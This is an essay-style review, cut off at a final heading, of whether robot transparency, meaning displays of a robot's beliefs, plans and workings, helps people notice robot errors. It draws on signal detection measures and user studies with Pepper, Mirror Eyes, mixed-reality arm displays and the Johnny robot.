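# How transparency in a social robot's explanations affects whether users notice its errors

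## Transparency, robot errors and how noticing is measured

Social robots work among people and communicate with them by speech, gesture or a screen. Many disclose something about their own workings, such as what their cameras have detected, where their arm will move next or why a task failed. Researchers in human-robot interaction call this transparency, and they value it partly because it tends to raise trust and acceptance. It is harder to measure whether transparency also helps people notice a robot's errors, which is a separate question.

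A robot that tidies a flat might store a location for each object after its owner shows it where things go. Suppose the scissors belong in the top drawer, but the camera misjudges the height and the robot records the second drawer. The robot's software detects no error, so the robot will put the scissors in the second drawer and report the job done. No self-test would catch the mistake, because only the owner knows where the scissors should go. The owner can catch it only if something lets them compare the stored location with the intended one, such as a display beforehand or a failed search for the scissors afterwards.

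### What a robot can disclose

Transparency is the extent to which a robot discloses what it perceives, knows, intends or can do, and why. This definition is broad, and not everyone uses it. Alonso and de la Puente (2018), in *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, collected meanings that range from the predictability of a system to the traceability of its decisions. Rudaz and Licoppe (2025), in *Should robots display what they hear?*, follow a narrower usage, in which transparency covers what the robot is doing and "explainability" covers why. Sorting disclosures by their content is more useful for catching errors, because different content exposes different errors.

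A robot can disclose what it perceives or believes, where "belief" means only a stored record that the robot acts on. A screen that lists "scissors: second drawer" shows the owner the error before the scissors have moved. People seem to find it natural for a robot to give this kind of information. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) sorts the explanations that people expect from robots, and many of them refer to what the robot knows or has noticed, such as the user's preferred room temperature or a low fuel tank.

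The robot can also disclose what it is about to do. The tidying robot might announce that it is taking the scissors to the second drawer, or project its path on the floor. In the experiment reported in *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), people looked at a robot arm's planned movement and judged whether the arm would hit something. This kind of disclosure gives the user a chance to stop a bad action, but it doesn't necessarily reveal the false record behind the action, so the robot may try the same thing again.

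A robot can also explain how it works, including what it can and cannot do. If the owner learns that the camera confuses adjacent drawers in poor light, they know where to look, even though they have learned nothing about the scissors in particular. *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025) compares robots that volunteer their capabilities, robots that describe them only in response to the user, and robots that do neither. Its hypotheses concern satisfaction, ease of use, trust and willingness to use the robot again.

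Last, a robot can disclose why it acted. An explanation is a statement or display meant to tell a person why the robot did, does or will do something. "I put the scissors in the second drawer because that is where you showed me" reveals the robot's false belief, while "I put the scissors away so that nobody gets hurt" sounds at least as sensible but does not reveal it. An explanation is faithful if it gives the real cause of the behaviour, which fluency does not guarantee.

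### Errors that announce themselves and errors that do not

A robot error is an action or belief of the robot that departs from what the task or the user requires, whether or not the robot detects it. Engineers often distinguish errors from failures. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018), a review of 52 studies, describes how a fault, such as bad lighting, puts the system into an erroneous state, such as a misrecognised face, which then leads to a failure in what the robot does. In these terms, the wrong record is an error and the scissors in the wrong drawer are a failure. The broader definition of "robot error" covers both, because a user can notice the record on the screen or the scissors in the drawer.

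Honig and Oron-Gilad also borrow a classification of human errors from the psychologist James Reason. A slip is a correct intention carried out badly, like pressing the wrong button. A lapse is a failure of memory or attention, like forgetting to switch the robot off. A mistake is a wrong action carried out as intended. Reason also includes deliberate violations, which have no obvious counterpart in a tidying robot. The classification was made for people and applies only loosely to robots, but it is still useful. The robot slips if it aims for the top drawer and drops the scissors on the floor. It lapses if it leaves them on the table because the task was lost from its queue. It makes a mistake if it puts them, exactly as intended, in a drawer where they don't belong.

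These kinds of error differ greatly in how visible they are. Anyone in the room can see dropped scissors, and someone who remembers the instruction can also notice a lapse. A well-executed mistake looks like success to anyone who doesn't know what the robot was supposed to do, so disclosing the robot's beliefs matters most for this kind. The vocabulary is not settled. Giuliani, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions*, define errors as wrong actions due to a lack of knowledge and mistakes as actions that turn out to be wrong, so their "error" is close to Reason's "mistake".

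Errors also differ in whether the robot announces them. If the gripper closes on nothing and a sensor detects this, the robot can report that it could not grasp the scissors, and the user needs only to listen, not to be vigilant. An error is unannounced when the robot has not detected it and so cannot report it. Slips can be announced or unannounced, depending on the sensors. A mistake that rests on a false record will nearly always go unannounced, since a robot that could detect that the record was false would presumably have corrected it. Frijns, Hirschmanner and colleagues (2024) used a scenario much like the scissors example in an experiment with a Pepper robot. In their paper, *Human-in-the-loop error detection in an object organization task with a social robot*, they observe that earlier work often assumes the robot has already detected its failure.

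In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) studied announced failure in an online experiment with 186 people. Each person watched three videos of a Fetch robot, an arm on a wheeled base, trying to pick up a screw and place it in a caddy. Something went wrong in every video because the screw bin was empty, somebody moved it, or the caddy was out of reach. The experiment varied the robot's announcement of the problem.

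- In the baseline version it said only "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive version waited for an action to fail, then named the subgoal and the action that had failed, along the lines of "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
- The proactive version kept checking the assumptions behind the task and, when one of them broke, said which one and what it would therefore be unable to do, before attempting the doomed action.

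Trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 3.66 for the bare announcement, 4.08 for the reactive explanation and 4.47 for the proactive one. LeMasurier and colleagues also tested understanding by asking people to pick the cause of the failure from a list. When the caddy was out of reach, 33% chose correctly after the bare announcement, 39% after the reactive explanation and 81% after the proactive one. When the bin was empty, the figures were 24%, 38% and 63%. In the empty-bin case, 52% of the people who heard the reactive explanation wrongly concluded that the robot had failed to detect screws in the bin, compared with 5% of those who heard the bare announcement. The reactive template gives the failed action as the reason for the failure, and about half the listeners seem to have accepted that explanation.

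Better explanations of failure led to better diagnosis and more trust. This doesn't show that explanation helps people notice errors, because every video contained a failure and every robot, including the baseline, announced it. Participants never had to notice an error unaided, and there were no failure-free videos to test whether they would raise false alarms.

### Hits, false alarms and the two things behind them

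To measure detection, an experimenter has to mix erroneous actions with correct ones and keep the robot from saying which is which. The person then judges whether each action was an error. Identifying an error is a hit, and taking it for correct behaviour is a miss. Taking a correct action for an error is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct acceptance (textbooks say "correct rejection", because the person rejects the idea that anything was wrong).

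Counting hits is not enough to measure noticing, because anyone can get a perfect hit rate by objecting to everything. *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* gives this as the reason for a fuller analysis, noting that a person who always predicts a collision will catch every real one but will also keep halting an arm that was going to miss. That strategy is fine where false alarms do no harm, but in shared work with a robot they waste time.

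The standard remedy is signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain for working researchers in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*. In this theory, each action gives the observer some amount of evidence that something is wrong, perhaps only a feeling that the scissors went a bit low. Errors produce more of this evidence on average than correct actions do, but the amounts overlap, so a correct action can look stranger than an error. The observer calls an action an error when the evidence passes a threshold.

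Two separate things therefore determine the answers. Sensitivity is how well the person tells errors from correct actions, and it depends on how far apart the two distributions of evidence lie. The response criterion is how much evidence the person needs before calling something an error. From the judgements one can estimate both:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

$H$ is the hit rate, the number of hits divided by the number of errors the robot made. $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the number of false alarms divided by the number of correct actions. The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal (bell) curve, in standard deviations from the mean. For example, $z(0.5)$ is 0, $z(0.84)$ is about 1 and $z(0.1)$ is about −1.28. The sensitivity $d'$ ("d prime") is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average evidence from errors and the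 average evidence from correct actions. A $d'$ of zero means the person cannot tell errors from correct actions. The criterion $c$ is the distance of the threshold from the neutral point midway between the two averages. It is positive when the person is reluctant to call things errors and negative when they do so readily.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the tidying robot performs 100 actions, 20 of them errors, and that three groups of people judge the actions. The first group gets no explanation, the second sees a display of what the robot believes about each object, and the third hears a confident, reassuring reason for every action.

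| | Hits (of 20) | False alarms (of 80) | $H$ | $F$ | $d'$ | $c$ | Correct judgements (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84 |
| Revealing display | 16 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.22 | 88 |
| Reassuring explanation | 8 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.025 | 1.71 | 1.11 | 86 |

When the robot gives no explanation, the hit rate of 0.60 has a $z$-score of 0.253 and the false-alarm rate of 0.10 has a $z$-score of −1.282. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a $d'$ of 1.53, and minus half their sum gives a $c$ of 0.51. These users can tell errors from correct actions moderately well and lean somewhat towards not reporting an error.

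With the revealing display, people catch four more errors and raise no more false alarms, so $d'$ rises to 2.12. The criterion, $c$, falls from 0.51 to 0.22, even though people object to correct actions exactly as often as before. This is because $c$ measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between the two distributions. The display pushes the evidence from errors further out, which moves the midpoint closer to the unchanged threshold.

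With the reassuring explanation, people catch 8 errors instead of 12, but they are no worse at telling errors from correct actions, since $d'$ is 1.71, no lower than without an explanation. (The small rise isn't meaningful, because one hit fewer would bring it down to 1.57.) However, $c$ has more than doubled, which means that people want much more evidence before they object. They object to 10 actions in all instead of 20. Hits alone can't distinguish this reluctance from a reduced ability to spot errors. Overall accuracy is misleading too, because it rises from 84 to 86 even though people let 12 errors pass instead of 8. It rises because most of the robot's actions are correct, so not objecting is usually right.

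The distinction between sensitivity and criterion matters because the remedies differ. Stanislaw and Todorov cite quality-control inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. Usually their criterion has changed but their sensitivity hasn't, so a remedy for declining sensitivity would fail. Similarly, if a chatty robot has made its owner reluctant to object, giving the owner a reason to be suspicious may help more than a sharper display.

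The measure $d'$ is independent of the criterion only if the evidence follows a normal distribution for both errors and correct actions, with the same spread for each. Researchers can test this assumption with graded confidence ratings, but not with plain yes-or-no judgements. It could easily fail for robots, since a display might make some errors obvious and leave others as hard to notice as before, which would widen the spread for errors only. A hit rate of 1 or a false-alarm rate of 0 also makes $z$ infinite, and an experiment that stages only two or three errors per person will often produce such rates. One common fix is to add 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the total numbers of errors and correct actions, before calculating the rates.

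### Why ratings cannot stand in for detection

Measuring whether people notice errors takes many trials and a robot that makes errors at planned times. It is far easier to ask people afterwards how transparent the robot seemed, or how much they trusted it. The most careful questionnaire on perceived transparency is the Transparency Of RObots Scale (TOROS), which Angelopoulos, Lacroix and colleagues (2025) developed with 1,223 participants in *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*. People rate 26 statements, in three groups, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Illegibility covers how hard people find the robot to understand ("The robot's overall functioning is a mystery to me"), Explainability covers the perceived quality of its explanations, and Predictability covers how well people feel they can foresee what it will do.

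The scale distinguishes well between transparent and opaque robot behavior. When 901 people watched a video of a robot behaving in one of these two ways, the two groups' ratings differed by about two standard deviations. Experimenters should probably use the scale to check whether people perceive a supposedly transparent robot as transparent, though participants in these tests only saw pictures or videos and did not interact with a robot.

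But none of the TOROS statements has a right answer, so the scale measures how well users feel they understand the robot. A user who is told that the scissors are away so that nobody gets hurt can sincerely agree that "The robot provides clear explanations for its actions", and find the robot predictable, even if the scissors are in the wrong drawer. Noticing errors depends on whether users understand each action correctly, which a single score at the end of a session can't show.

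Trust is an even worse substitute for measuring whether users notice errors. Perceived transparency, as measured by TOROS, correlated with trust in the robot's performance at 0.68 in the English version, 0.59 in the German and 0.32 in the Italian. One of the paper's reviewers asked whether the scales were all measuring some common factor. Angelopoulos and colleagues replied that they expect transparency to lead to trust, and that their manipulation changed the transparency ratings much more than the trust ratings. That is a reasonable defence of the scale, but it doesn't establish how either rating relates to errors.

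In the worked example, the people with the revealing display caught 16 of the robot's 20 errors, so they have good reason to trust it less than the people who caught 8. Trust might rise because a robot performs well, or because people understand and forgive its failures. It might also rise because of overtrust, which means relying on a robot more than its performance warrants, and higher trust ratings would then go with more missed errors. The Fetch robot filmed by LeMasurier and colleagues failed at its task in every video, but people trusted it more when it gave proactive explanations than when it gave none.

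## The case that showing a robot's knowledge and plans exposes its errors

The most direct argument for transparency is that the user and the robot each have only part of the information needed to find an error. In the case of the misplaced scissors, the owner knows the right drawer and the robot has the false record, so showing the record on a screen lets the owner compare the two.

In steps, the argument runs like this:

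1. The user knows what the correct belief or action would be.
2. The robot makes its own belief or plan visible.
3. The user compares the two.
4. A mismatch reveals an error. If the robot disclosed its belief or plan early enough, the user can step in before it acts.

According to this argument, users need to know very little to notice an error. The owner only has to remember where the scissors go, not understand how the camera works or why it confused the drawers. Still, any of the steps can fail. A guest minding the flat may not know the right drawer, and the robot may disclose its route but not the faulty record. Comparing what the robot discloses with what the user knows also takes attention and memory, so a lot depends on how the robot presents the information.

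People sometimes step in before an error happens if they can see it coming. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task* (2025), one participant said "No, not that one" on noticing that the laundry sorter, called Laundrobot, was about to drop a garment in the wrong basket. Laundrobot's movement revealed the plan just before the drop. A display of the plan could have warned the participant sooner.

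### What museum visitors caught

Frijns and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment at a museum of science and technology in Vienna, with 31 visitors aged 17 to 76. They had recruited 33 but excluded two who could not correctly say afterwards how the robot had communicated with them. Each visitor arranged six workshop items on the shelves of a cupboard: wood glue, a package of glue, tape, a measuring tape, a multimeter and some soldering tin. A Pepper robot scanned the cupboard with its camera, reported where it had located each item and asked whether this was right. If the visitor said no, it moved to one side, scanned again and asked once more.

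Every visitor went through this three times. In one round Pepper described the locations in speech, in another it showed them as labelled icons on its tablet, and in another it did both. The order varied between visitors. After each round, visitors filled in a form asking whether the robot had made errors about the locations or any other errors.

The robot's mistakes came from a working object detector, whereas many experiments on robot failure stage them. The software registered none of these mistakes. Of 122 scans, 58 contained at least one error. The detector missed an item 69 times, listed an item that wasn't there (a marker or a pair of pliers) seven times, and reported an item in the wrong place four times.

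| What the visitor did | Interactions (of 93) |
|---|---|
| Correctly judged that there was no error | 41 |
| Correctly identified the detector's errors | 31 |
| Reported only other kinds of error, such as misheard speech | 12 |
| Misjudged the report, wholly or partly | 9 |

The first three rows add up to 84 interactions, which gives the 90.3% success rate that Frijns and colleagues report. That rate somewhat overstates how well visitors detected errors, because more than half of the interactions contained no detector error. The detector erred for 11 visitors in the first round, 11 in the second and 17 in the third, for a total of 39 interactions. Visitors fully identified the errors in 31 of these, or about 79% (inferred from the paper's counts, not reported in it). False alarms were very rare, with only one reported error that the researchers couldn't trace to anything.

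In two of the nine misjudgements, the detector had overlooked items and the visitor reported no error. In two more, the visitor named one missing item but not another. Two visitors didn't report an extra item, although one of them mentioned it to the researcher. Two others complained that Pepper couldn't show one item standing behind another, which seems a fair criticism of the display but isn't quite a detection error. The last misjudgement was the untraceable complaint.

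People who can see or hear a robot's record catch most of the errors in it. But all three versions disclosed the record, so this isn't evidence that transparency raised detection.

The right comparison is also not obvious. Pepper never moved any of the items, so a visitor who got no report would have had nothing to judge. A fair control would need a robot that goes on to tidy the cupboard itself. People without a display could then notice the glue on the wrong shelf, but only after the robot had put it there. The experiment could measure how many errors people notice only with the display, and how much sooner the display lets them notice the others.

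### Why a spoken list hides what it leaves out

Five of the nine misjudgements occurred with speech alone, two with the tablet alone and two with both. With 31 interactions per version, a gap as large as five against two would occur by chance about four times in ten. Frijns and colleagues rightly don't claim a difference based on these counts, which are less informative than the individual cases.

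In one of them, Pepper's spoken report left out three of the six items. The visitor told the robot that the report was correct and recorded no error on the form. But the video shows the visitor telling the researcher that objects were missing, though what the robot had said about the others was right. This is a reasonable way to understand the question. If someone lists three true facts and asks "is that correct?", the truthful answer is yes. With a picture of a shelf, however, people tend to assume that it shows everything on the shelf.

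This matters a great deal for Pepper because most of its errors were omissions. A spoken list gives no sign that an item is missing, so the listener has to keep a tally. On the tablet, a missing item leaves a visible gap where the real shelf beside it has an object. A robot that began with "I found three objects" would probably expose most omissions even in speech.

Speech also doesn't last, so visitors had to remember each location while checking it against the cupboard. Pepper described each item partly by reference to the one before, as in "Next to the wood glue is the measuring tape". Visitors gave the risk of forgetting or mishearing as a reason for not wanting speech alone. With the tablet, people can look at the information again. Speech does, in principle, leave the eyes free to look at the cupboard.

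Most visitors preferred the combination of speech and tablet (23, against seven for the tablet alone and one for speech alone). Average frustration was also lower with the combination, at 9.5 on a scale of 100, against about 15 for either version alone. Some described the combination as a double confirmation. But the tablet alone led to no more misjudgements than the combination did, so the reasons to add speech, at least so far, are that it makes visitors more comfortable and that people who can't see the screen well need it.

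Finding one error also seems to make people stop looking for others. In three interactions, the report contained several errors and the visitor mentioned only one. Experimenters who only asked participants whether there was an error would count these interactions as successes. At home, the owner would correct the entry for the scissors and approve the rest of the list, including the robot's plan to put the batteries in the fridge.

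In seven of the 31 successes, the visitor told Pepper that its report was right and noted the error only on the form, so a robot that relied on the spoken answer would have missed the correction.

### Visitors who set traps

Pepper's detector did worse in the third round than in the first, partly, it seems, because visitors were trying to trick it. They never hid one item behind another in the first round, but did so four times in the second and five times in the third. The number of items that overlapped from the camera's point of view rose from three to six to ten. In interviews with 24 of the visitors, 11 said they had been testing the system in some way. One had started with a neat, symmetrical arrangement, then moved the items closer together, and finally turned the tube of glue on its side in case the robot was relying on the brand name, and the robot did make a mistake.

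Frijns and colleagues call this productive failure. The robot fails at its task, but the user learns something about what it can do. They point out that this doesn't fit the usual classifications of error. The visitor acted on purpose, so it wasn't a slip, a lapse or a mistake in Reason's sense. It wasn't really a violation either, because the visitor wanted to find out whether the robot would fail, not to make it fail. The failure also had no single source, since it took a limited detector, a curious person and an awkwardly placed tube of glue. Frijns and colleagues think designers should leave room for this kind of play where little is at stake, and that seems right.

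A museum visitor who has just laid the glue on its side to see what happens will look for the glue in the robot's report. An owner who has shown the robot where forty things go, and is in a hurry, has no such clue. The museum's detection figures therefore probably overstate how well people check. But Pepper couldn't act on its record, so visitors had little to lose by letting an error through, which could make the figures too low. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

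Seeing an error also doesn't tell people what caused it. One visitor forgot to put the soldering tin in the cupboard and left it beside a shelf. Pepper reported it as being on the shelf. The visitor concluded that the robot had a database of the six items, looked for exactly those every time, and so failed to detect that the tin wasn't there. In fact, the researchers had defined the shelf area in the software as slightly wider than the shelf, so when the camera saw the tin, the software assigned it to the shelf. The display helped the visitor notice the robot's false belief, but the visitor left with a false theory of its cause, which could mislead them later. Someone who believes that the robot always lists every known item would expect it never to overlook one, but overlooking items was its most common error.

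### Stopping a robot that shows where its attention is

In *Mirror Eyes*, Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can use what a robot shows them to interrupt it while it is making a mistake, rather than check a finished record as people did in the museum. Their robot has two arms and a head with a wide screen showing a pair of stylised eyes. In both versions of the experiment, the head and eyes turned towards whatever the robot was attending to. In the Mirror Eyes version, each pupil, about two and a half centimetres across, also showed a live image of that thing, like a reflection. If the robot was about to put a bottle on the red plate, a small red plate appeared in its eyes before the arm moved.

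The 33 participants read out instructions such as "put the purple can onto the red plate" and had to say "stop" if the robot did something else. With each version of the eyes, the robot carried out one instruction correctly, once picked up the wrong object (an early error), and once took the right object to the wrong plate (a late error). Krüger and colleagues produced the errors by prompting the robot's language model to misinterpret certain labels. They told participants nothing about the eyes.

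| Mean time to "stop" (seconds) | Ordinary eyes | Mirror Eyes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early error (wrong object) | 5.52 | 4.66 | 0.86 |
| Late error (wrong plate) | 15.76 | 14.58 | 1.18 |
| Both | 10.32 | 9.47 | 0.85 |

The reflections therefore saved roughly a second, which can matter if the robot is about to pour coffee on a laptop. This is better evidence for the argument than the museum study because it compares more disclosure with less. Even the ordinary eyes disclose something, since they point at the target.

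Participants with Mirror Eyes could have saved much more time. The eyes turned to the wrong plate well before the arm did, and Krüger and colleagues observed that most of these participants appeared to notice, but they waited until the arm confirmed the error. The fastest response to a late error came after 4.29 seconds with Mirror Eyes and 14.09 seconds with ordinary eyes, and the paper describes a subset of participants who stopped the robot about ten seconds sooner. Three such people in a group of about thirty would lower the average by one second, so a few participants may account for most of the improvement on late errors. This is also an inference, but it fits the spread of the times for late errors, which had a standard deviation of 2.90 seconds with Mirror Eyes and 1.31 with ordinary eyes.

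Waiting for the arm to move is reasonable, because a robot might look at a plate either to put something there or to take stock of the table. The reflection shows what the robot is attending to but not why. In signal detection terms, many people seem to have picked up evidence of an error but judged it insufficient. When a person stops the robot depends both on when they notice the error and on how much evidence they want before speaking. The paper doesn't report how often people stopped a correct action, which would have helped to separate the two.

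People probably watch a robot's arm even more after its eyes prove unreliable. *Research Digest*, published by the eye-tracker maker Pupil Labs, describes research in which a robot's humanlike eyes drew people's attention to the correct target faster than the other displays did. When the cues became misleading, people immediately looked less at the robot's display and more at its arm. That is sensible, but it makes a display less useful as an early warning once it has been wrong a few times.

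Judging from the reported figures, the main statistical test in the Mirror Eyes study also probably treated repeated measurements from the same person as independent. With 33 people, two versions of the eyes and two errors for each version, there should be 132 stop times. The paper reports 124 degrees of freedom, which is what an analysis of four group averages gives if it includes 128 stop times and treats each as coming from a different person. An analysis that compared each person with themselves would normally have about 32. The true p-value could be higher or lower than the reported one, because ignoring the pairing overstates the amount of independent evidence but also loses the advantage of comparing people with themselves.

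The same arithmetic suggests that four stop times are missing, either because nobody said "stop" in those trials or because the recording failed. Even if all four were misses, people would have caught 97% of the errors, which leaves almost no room for a display to reduce misses. The errors were easy to notice because anyone who waited would see the wrong object in the gripper or the arm heading for the wrong plate. So the experiment shows that a display can help people notice errors sooner, but not that it exposes errors they would otherwise overlook.

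The participants were mainly students and researchers in engineering and the natural sciences, who may more readily than most people treat a picture in a robot's eye as a camera feed. They also liked the reflections very much. Their ratings of how well they could follow the robot's information processing rose from 3.42 to 4.90, well over one standard deviation, while their stop times improved by only about 0.4 standard deviations.

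### Comparisons with no display at all

Few studies directly compare showing a robot's knowledge and plans with not showing them, and most of the useful ones involve machines that aren't social robots. They still test the same process, in which users compare what the robot plans with what they can see is right.

The cleanest test of whether showing a robot's plans exposes its errors is in the 2017 paper *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*. In its experiment, 32 people judged whether each of 14 arm movements would hit the blocks on a table. They did this once while holding a stop button and watching the real arm move, once with the planned movement drawn on a monitor, and once with a headset that drew the plan over the real table. Average sensitivity ($d'$), which measures how well people told collisions from safe movements, was 0.82 with no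 display, 0.94 with the monitor and 1.79 with the headset. For a person who leans toward neither answer, a $d'$ of 0.82 means catching about 66% of collisions and wrongly objecting to 34% of safe movements, while 1.79 means catching about 81% and wrongly objecting to 19%.

The headset result strongly supports the argument, and because it is a difference in sensitivity, a greater readiness to object can't explain it. The monitor result is harder to reconcile with the argument, because the monitor showed the same plan but was not significantly better than showing nothing. The two displays differed in how much work it took to compare the plan with the scene. Monitor users had to steer a virtual camera around a three-dimensional scan of the table with a keyboard and mouse, and took 19.4 seconds per movement on average. Headset users saw the planned arm among the actual blocks and averaged 12.0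 seconds.

The comparison with no display calls for caution because that condition always came first, so people had already seen all 14 movements by the time they used the headset. Without a display, they also had to judge the arm as it moved, while both displays let them inspect a plan before anything moved. Neither problem affects the comparison between the headset and the monitor, whose order alternated.

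Later studies of augmented reality, which draws graphics over a view of the real surroundings, have had less consistent results. NYU Tandon's *Seeing Through a Robot's Eyes* reports that a phone overlay of a robot's goals, planned routes and safety zones made people significantly better at anticipating the robot and identifying potential hazards. Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026), in *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, compared augmented-reality glasses with a phone map showing the same information. Thirty people worked alongside a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that stood in for a disaster site. The experimenters paused the task three times to ask participants what was around them, what it meant and what would happen next.

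The glasses improved only basic awareness of the robot, such as where it was. People were no better at understanding what the robot was doing or predicting its next move, and no more aware of hazards in the room. Eye tracking suggested that this was because people no longer had to look down at a map but gave the attention they saved to the graphics instead of the room. This is a problem for step 3, because a person absorbed in the robot's plan isn't comparing it with anything. Both groups had the information, so the study can't show what effect the information itself had.

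*Demonstration Based Explainable AI for Learning from Demonstration Methods* (2024) does include a group without disclosure. People teaching a robot by demonstration predicted its behaviour more accurately when they received explanatory feedback than when they received none, but they did not feel that they understood it any better. With the Mirror Eyes, people's feeling of understanding improved far more than their behaviour did. Together, the two studies make it hard to use people's feeling of understanding as a guide to their performance, or the reverse.

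The evidence is weaker when a robot's plan is a sequence of steps rather than a movement. In *SHRIMP*, Schroder, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 35 people instruct a two-armed robot to do jobs such as setting a table, and varied whether they could see the plan that a language model had generated. Seeing the high-level plan without being able to edit it did not significantly raise ratings of transparency. Adding step-by-step inspection and editing did raise them compared with no plan, but no version made the tasks more successful. The study didn't measure how many faulty plans people recognised, and every version let them preview the result in a simulation, which may already have exposed most of the faults.

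In *PerceptTwin*, Gauthier, Morin and Paull (2026) tested a preview of this kind by asking 93 people to predict whether a robot's plan would succeed. In one condition people watched a video of the scene as the robot had mapped it, and in the other a simulation of the plan. Some plans failed because a step was impossible for the robot. Others ran to the end, and people had to judge whether the final arrangement was what the task required.

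The simulation made people significantly more accurate, by up to 18%, only on plans with impossible steps. The simulator could display an error message for those plans, so people were partly relying on the message to identify the error. When a plan ran to the end, people had to make the comparison themselves, and the improvement was not statistically significant. Few questions involved such plans, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit.

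Gauthier and colleagues suggest why people need help with the impossible steps. One plan for putting a mug in the fridge had the robot pick up the mug and then open the door. That looks fine to people, who could open the door with their other hand. The participants knew that the robot had only one arm, but they may still have read "pick up" as if they were doing it themselves.

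## The case that people must first understand how the robot works

The museum visitors could check Pepper's report without knowing much about Pepper, because a list of items and shelves needs little explanation. A red box around a cup in a robot's camera image needs more, because it might mean that the robot has found the cup, is about to grab it, or can't identify it. A user who guesses wrong could end up more confused than one who never saw the box.

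Some researchers argue that a display of a robot's internal states is useful only to someone who can interpret it. That requires a mental model, a working idea of what the robot can do and how it does it. Everyone brings some model to a robot, but it may be a poor one. Honig and Oron-Gilad note that people infer models that fit their experience even when nothing else supports them, and that they often hold inconsistent beliefs about different parts of a system. An owner might know that a robot finds the scissors by a printed tag and still expect it to find them after the tag has come off.

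People may find errors harder to understand when a robot seems human. Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues argue in *Why robots should be technical* (2020) that people apply what they know about humans to such a robot, so they expect it to recognise a cup by looking at it and to understand any reasonable sentence. When it does neither, they can't tell why. Hindemith and colleagues think robots should instead convey the technical concepts they run on, including their limits, in terms a non-expert can follow.

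### Three failed attempts to teach a robot the word "cup"

To test this, Hindemith and colleagues showed 122 people in the United States online videos of a person teaching Johnny, a wheeled robot, the name of an object. The object, a cup, has a printed marker on it, similar to a QR code. Johnny identifies the marker, not the cup, and stores the spoken name under the marker's number. In a successful lesson, the person says "Learn an object!", shows the marker to Johnny's lower camera and then says "This is cup".

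Everyone watched a successful lesson first, followed by three failed ones in random order.

- In the marker failure, the person held the cup with the marker facing sideways, so Johnny waited for a marker until its time ran out.
- In the phrase failure, the person said "It is a cup" instead of "This is a cup". Johnny's software matched sentences against a fixed grammar that did not include this one.
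- In the order failure, the person named the cup before showing it. Johnny's program moved through a fixed sequence of steps and expected the marker first.

One group of 24 people saw only these videos. A second group, of 38, first watched an instruction video about Johnny's camera, microphone and software. The video avoided human comparisons, explaining for example that the microphone processes speech input, never that Johnny "hears". A third group, of 29, had no instruction but saw a live display alongside every lesson. The display drew a green box around the marker that Johnny was tracking and red boxes around any others. A chat window showed each recognised sentence, in green if the software could interpret it and in red if not. An icon showed the current step, such as listening or scanning. The remaining 31 people got both the instruction video and the display.

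After each failed lesson, people wrote down what had gone wrong and why, and the researchers marked each explanation as correct or incorrect. The table compares each pair of groups using a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the groups did not really differ.

| Groups compared | Marker failure | Phrase failure | Order failure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
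| Both vs no information | 0.0024 | 0.0354 | 0.0183 | 0.0002 |
| Both vs video alone | 0.4074 | 0.0120 | 0.0388 | 0.0041 |
| Both vs display alone | 0.0634 | 0.0076 | 0.0002 | below 0.0001 |
| Video alone vs no information | 0.0163 | 0.8905 | 0.5874 | 0.2215 |
| Display alone vs no information | 0.2082 | 0.6610 | 0.2534 | 0.7457 |
| Video alone vs display alone | 0.2576 | 0.7404 | 0.0640 | 0.0978 |

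Across all three failures, only the combination clearly improved people's explanations. The phrase failure suggests why. A red bubble around "It is a cup" makes the cause nearly obvious to someone who has learned that Johnny accepts only certain sentences, but it doesn't explain the failure to someone who hasn't. A viewer without the display may know that phrasing matters but can't see that this phrase was the problem.

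The p-values are consistent with the group sizes only if nobody adjusted them for the six comparisons in each column. If we multiply them by six, a strict adjustment, the combination is still significantly ahead of every other group over all three failures. But five of the eight significant results for single failures are no longer significant, including the one suggesting that the video alone helped with the marker failure.

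It is less clear that the combination worked by giving people a better mental model. When asked about Johnny's components, people who had seen the instruction video were much more likely to mention the microphone. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the robot's skills they listed, such as recognising speech or objects (p = 0.0838). Hindemith and colleagues suspect that the video covered too much, and that people remembered the hardware because it came first. Perhaps the video mostly taught people which parts of the display to watch, which would still be useful but would fall short of understanding the robot.

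### Whether the display alone did harm

Hindemith and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the display on its own made people worse at explaining failures by distracting them with too much information. People who saw only the display did slightly worse overall than people with no information, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about three times in four (p = 0.7457). The p-values imply that the display group did a little worse on the phrase and order failures and a little better on the marker failure, but none of these differences was significant. With 29 people in one group and 24 in the other, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

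Information overload is still a plausible worry. The display put two camera images, a chat window and an icon on the screen, with the lesson in the bottom right. An experiment would have to compare a full display with a sparser one to find out whether the amount of information was the problem. Users of other displays have been happier. In *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange*, a paper on cooperation between people and robots, 18 of 24 users called one display a good tool for understanding the situation, and 16 of 24 thought the same of another. One user said the visual cues didn't clutter the scene. But these opinions don't show whether people could explain a failure.

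### Explaining a failure is different from noticing one

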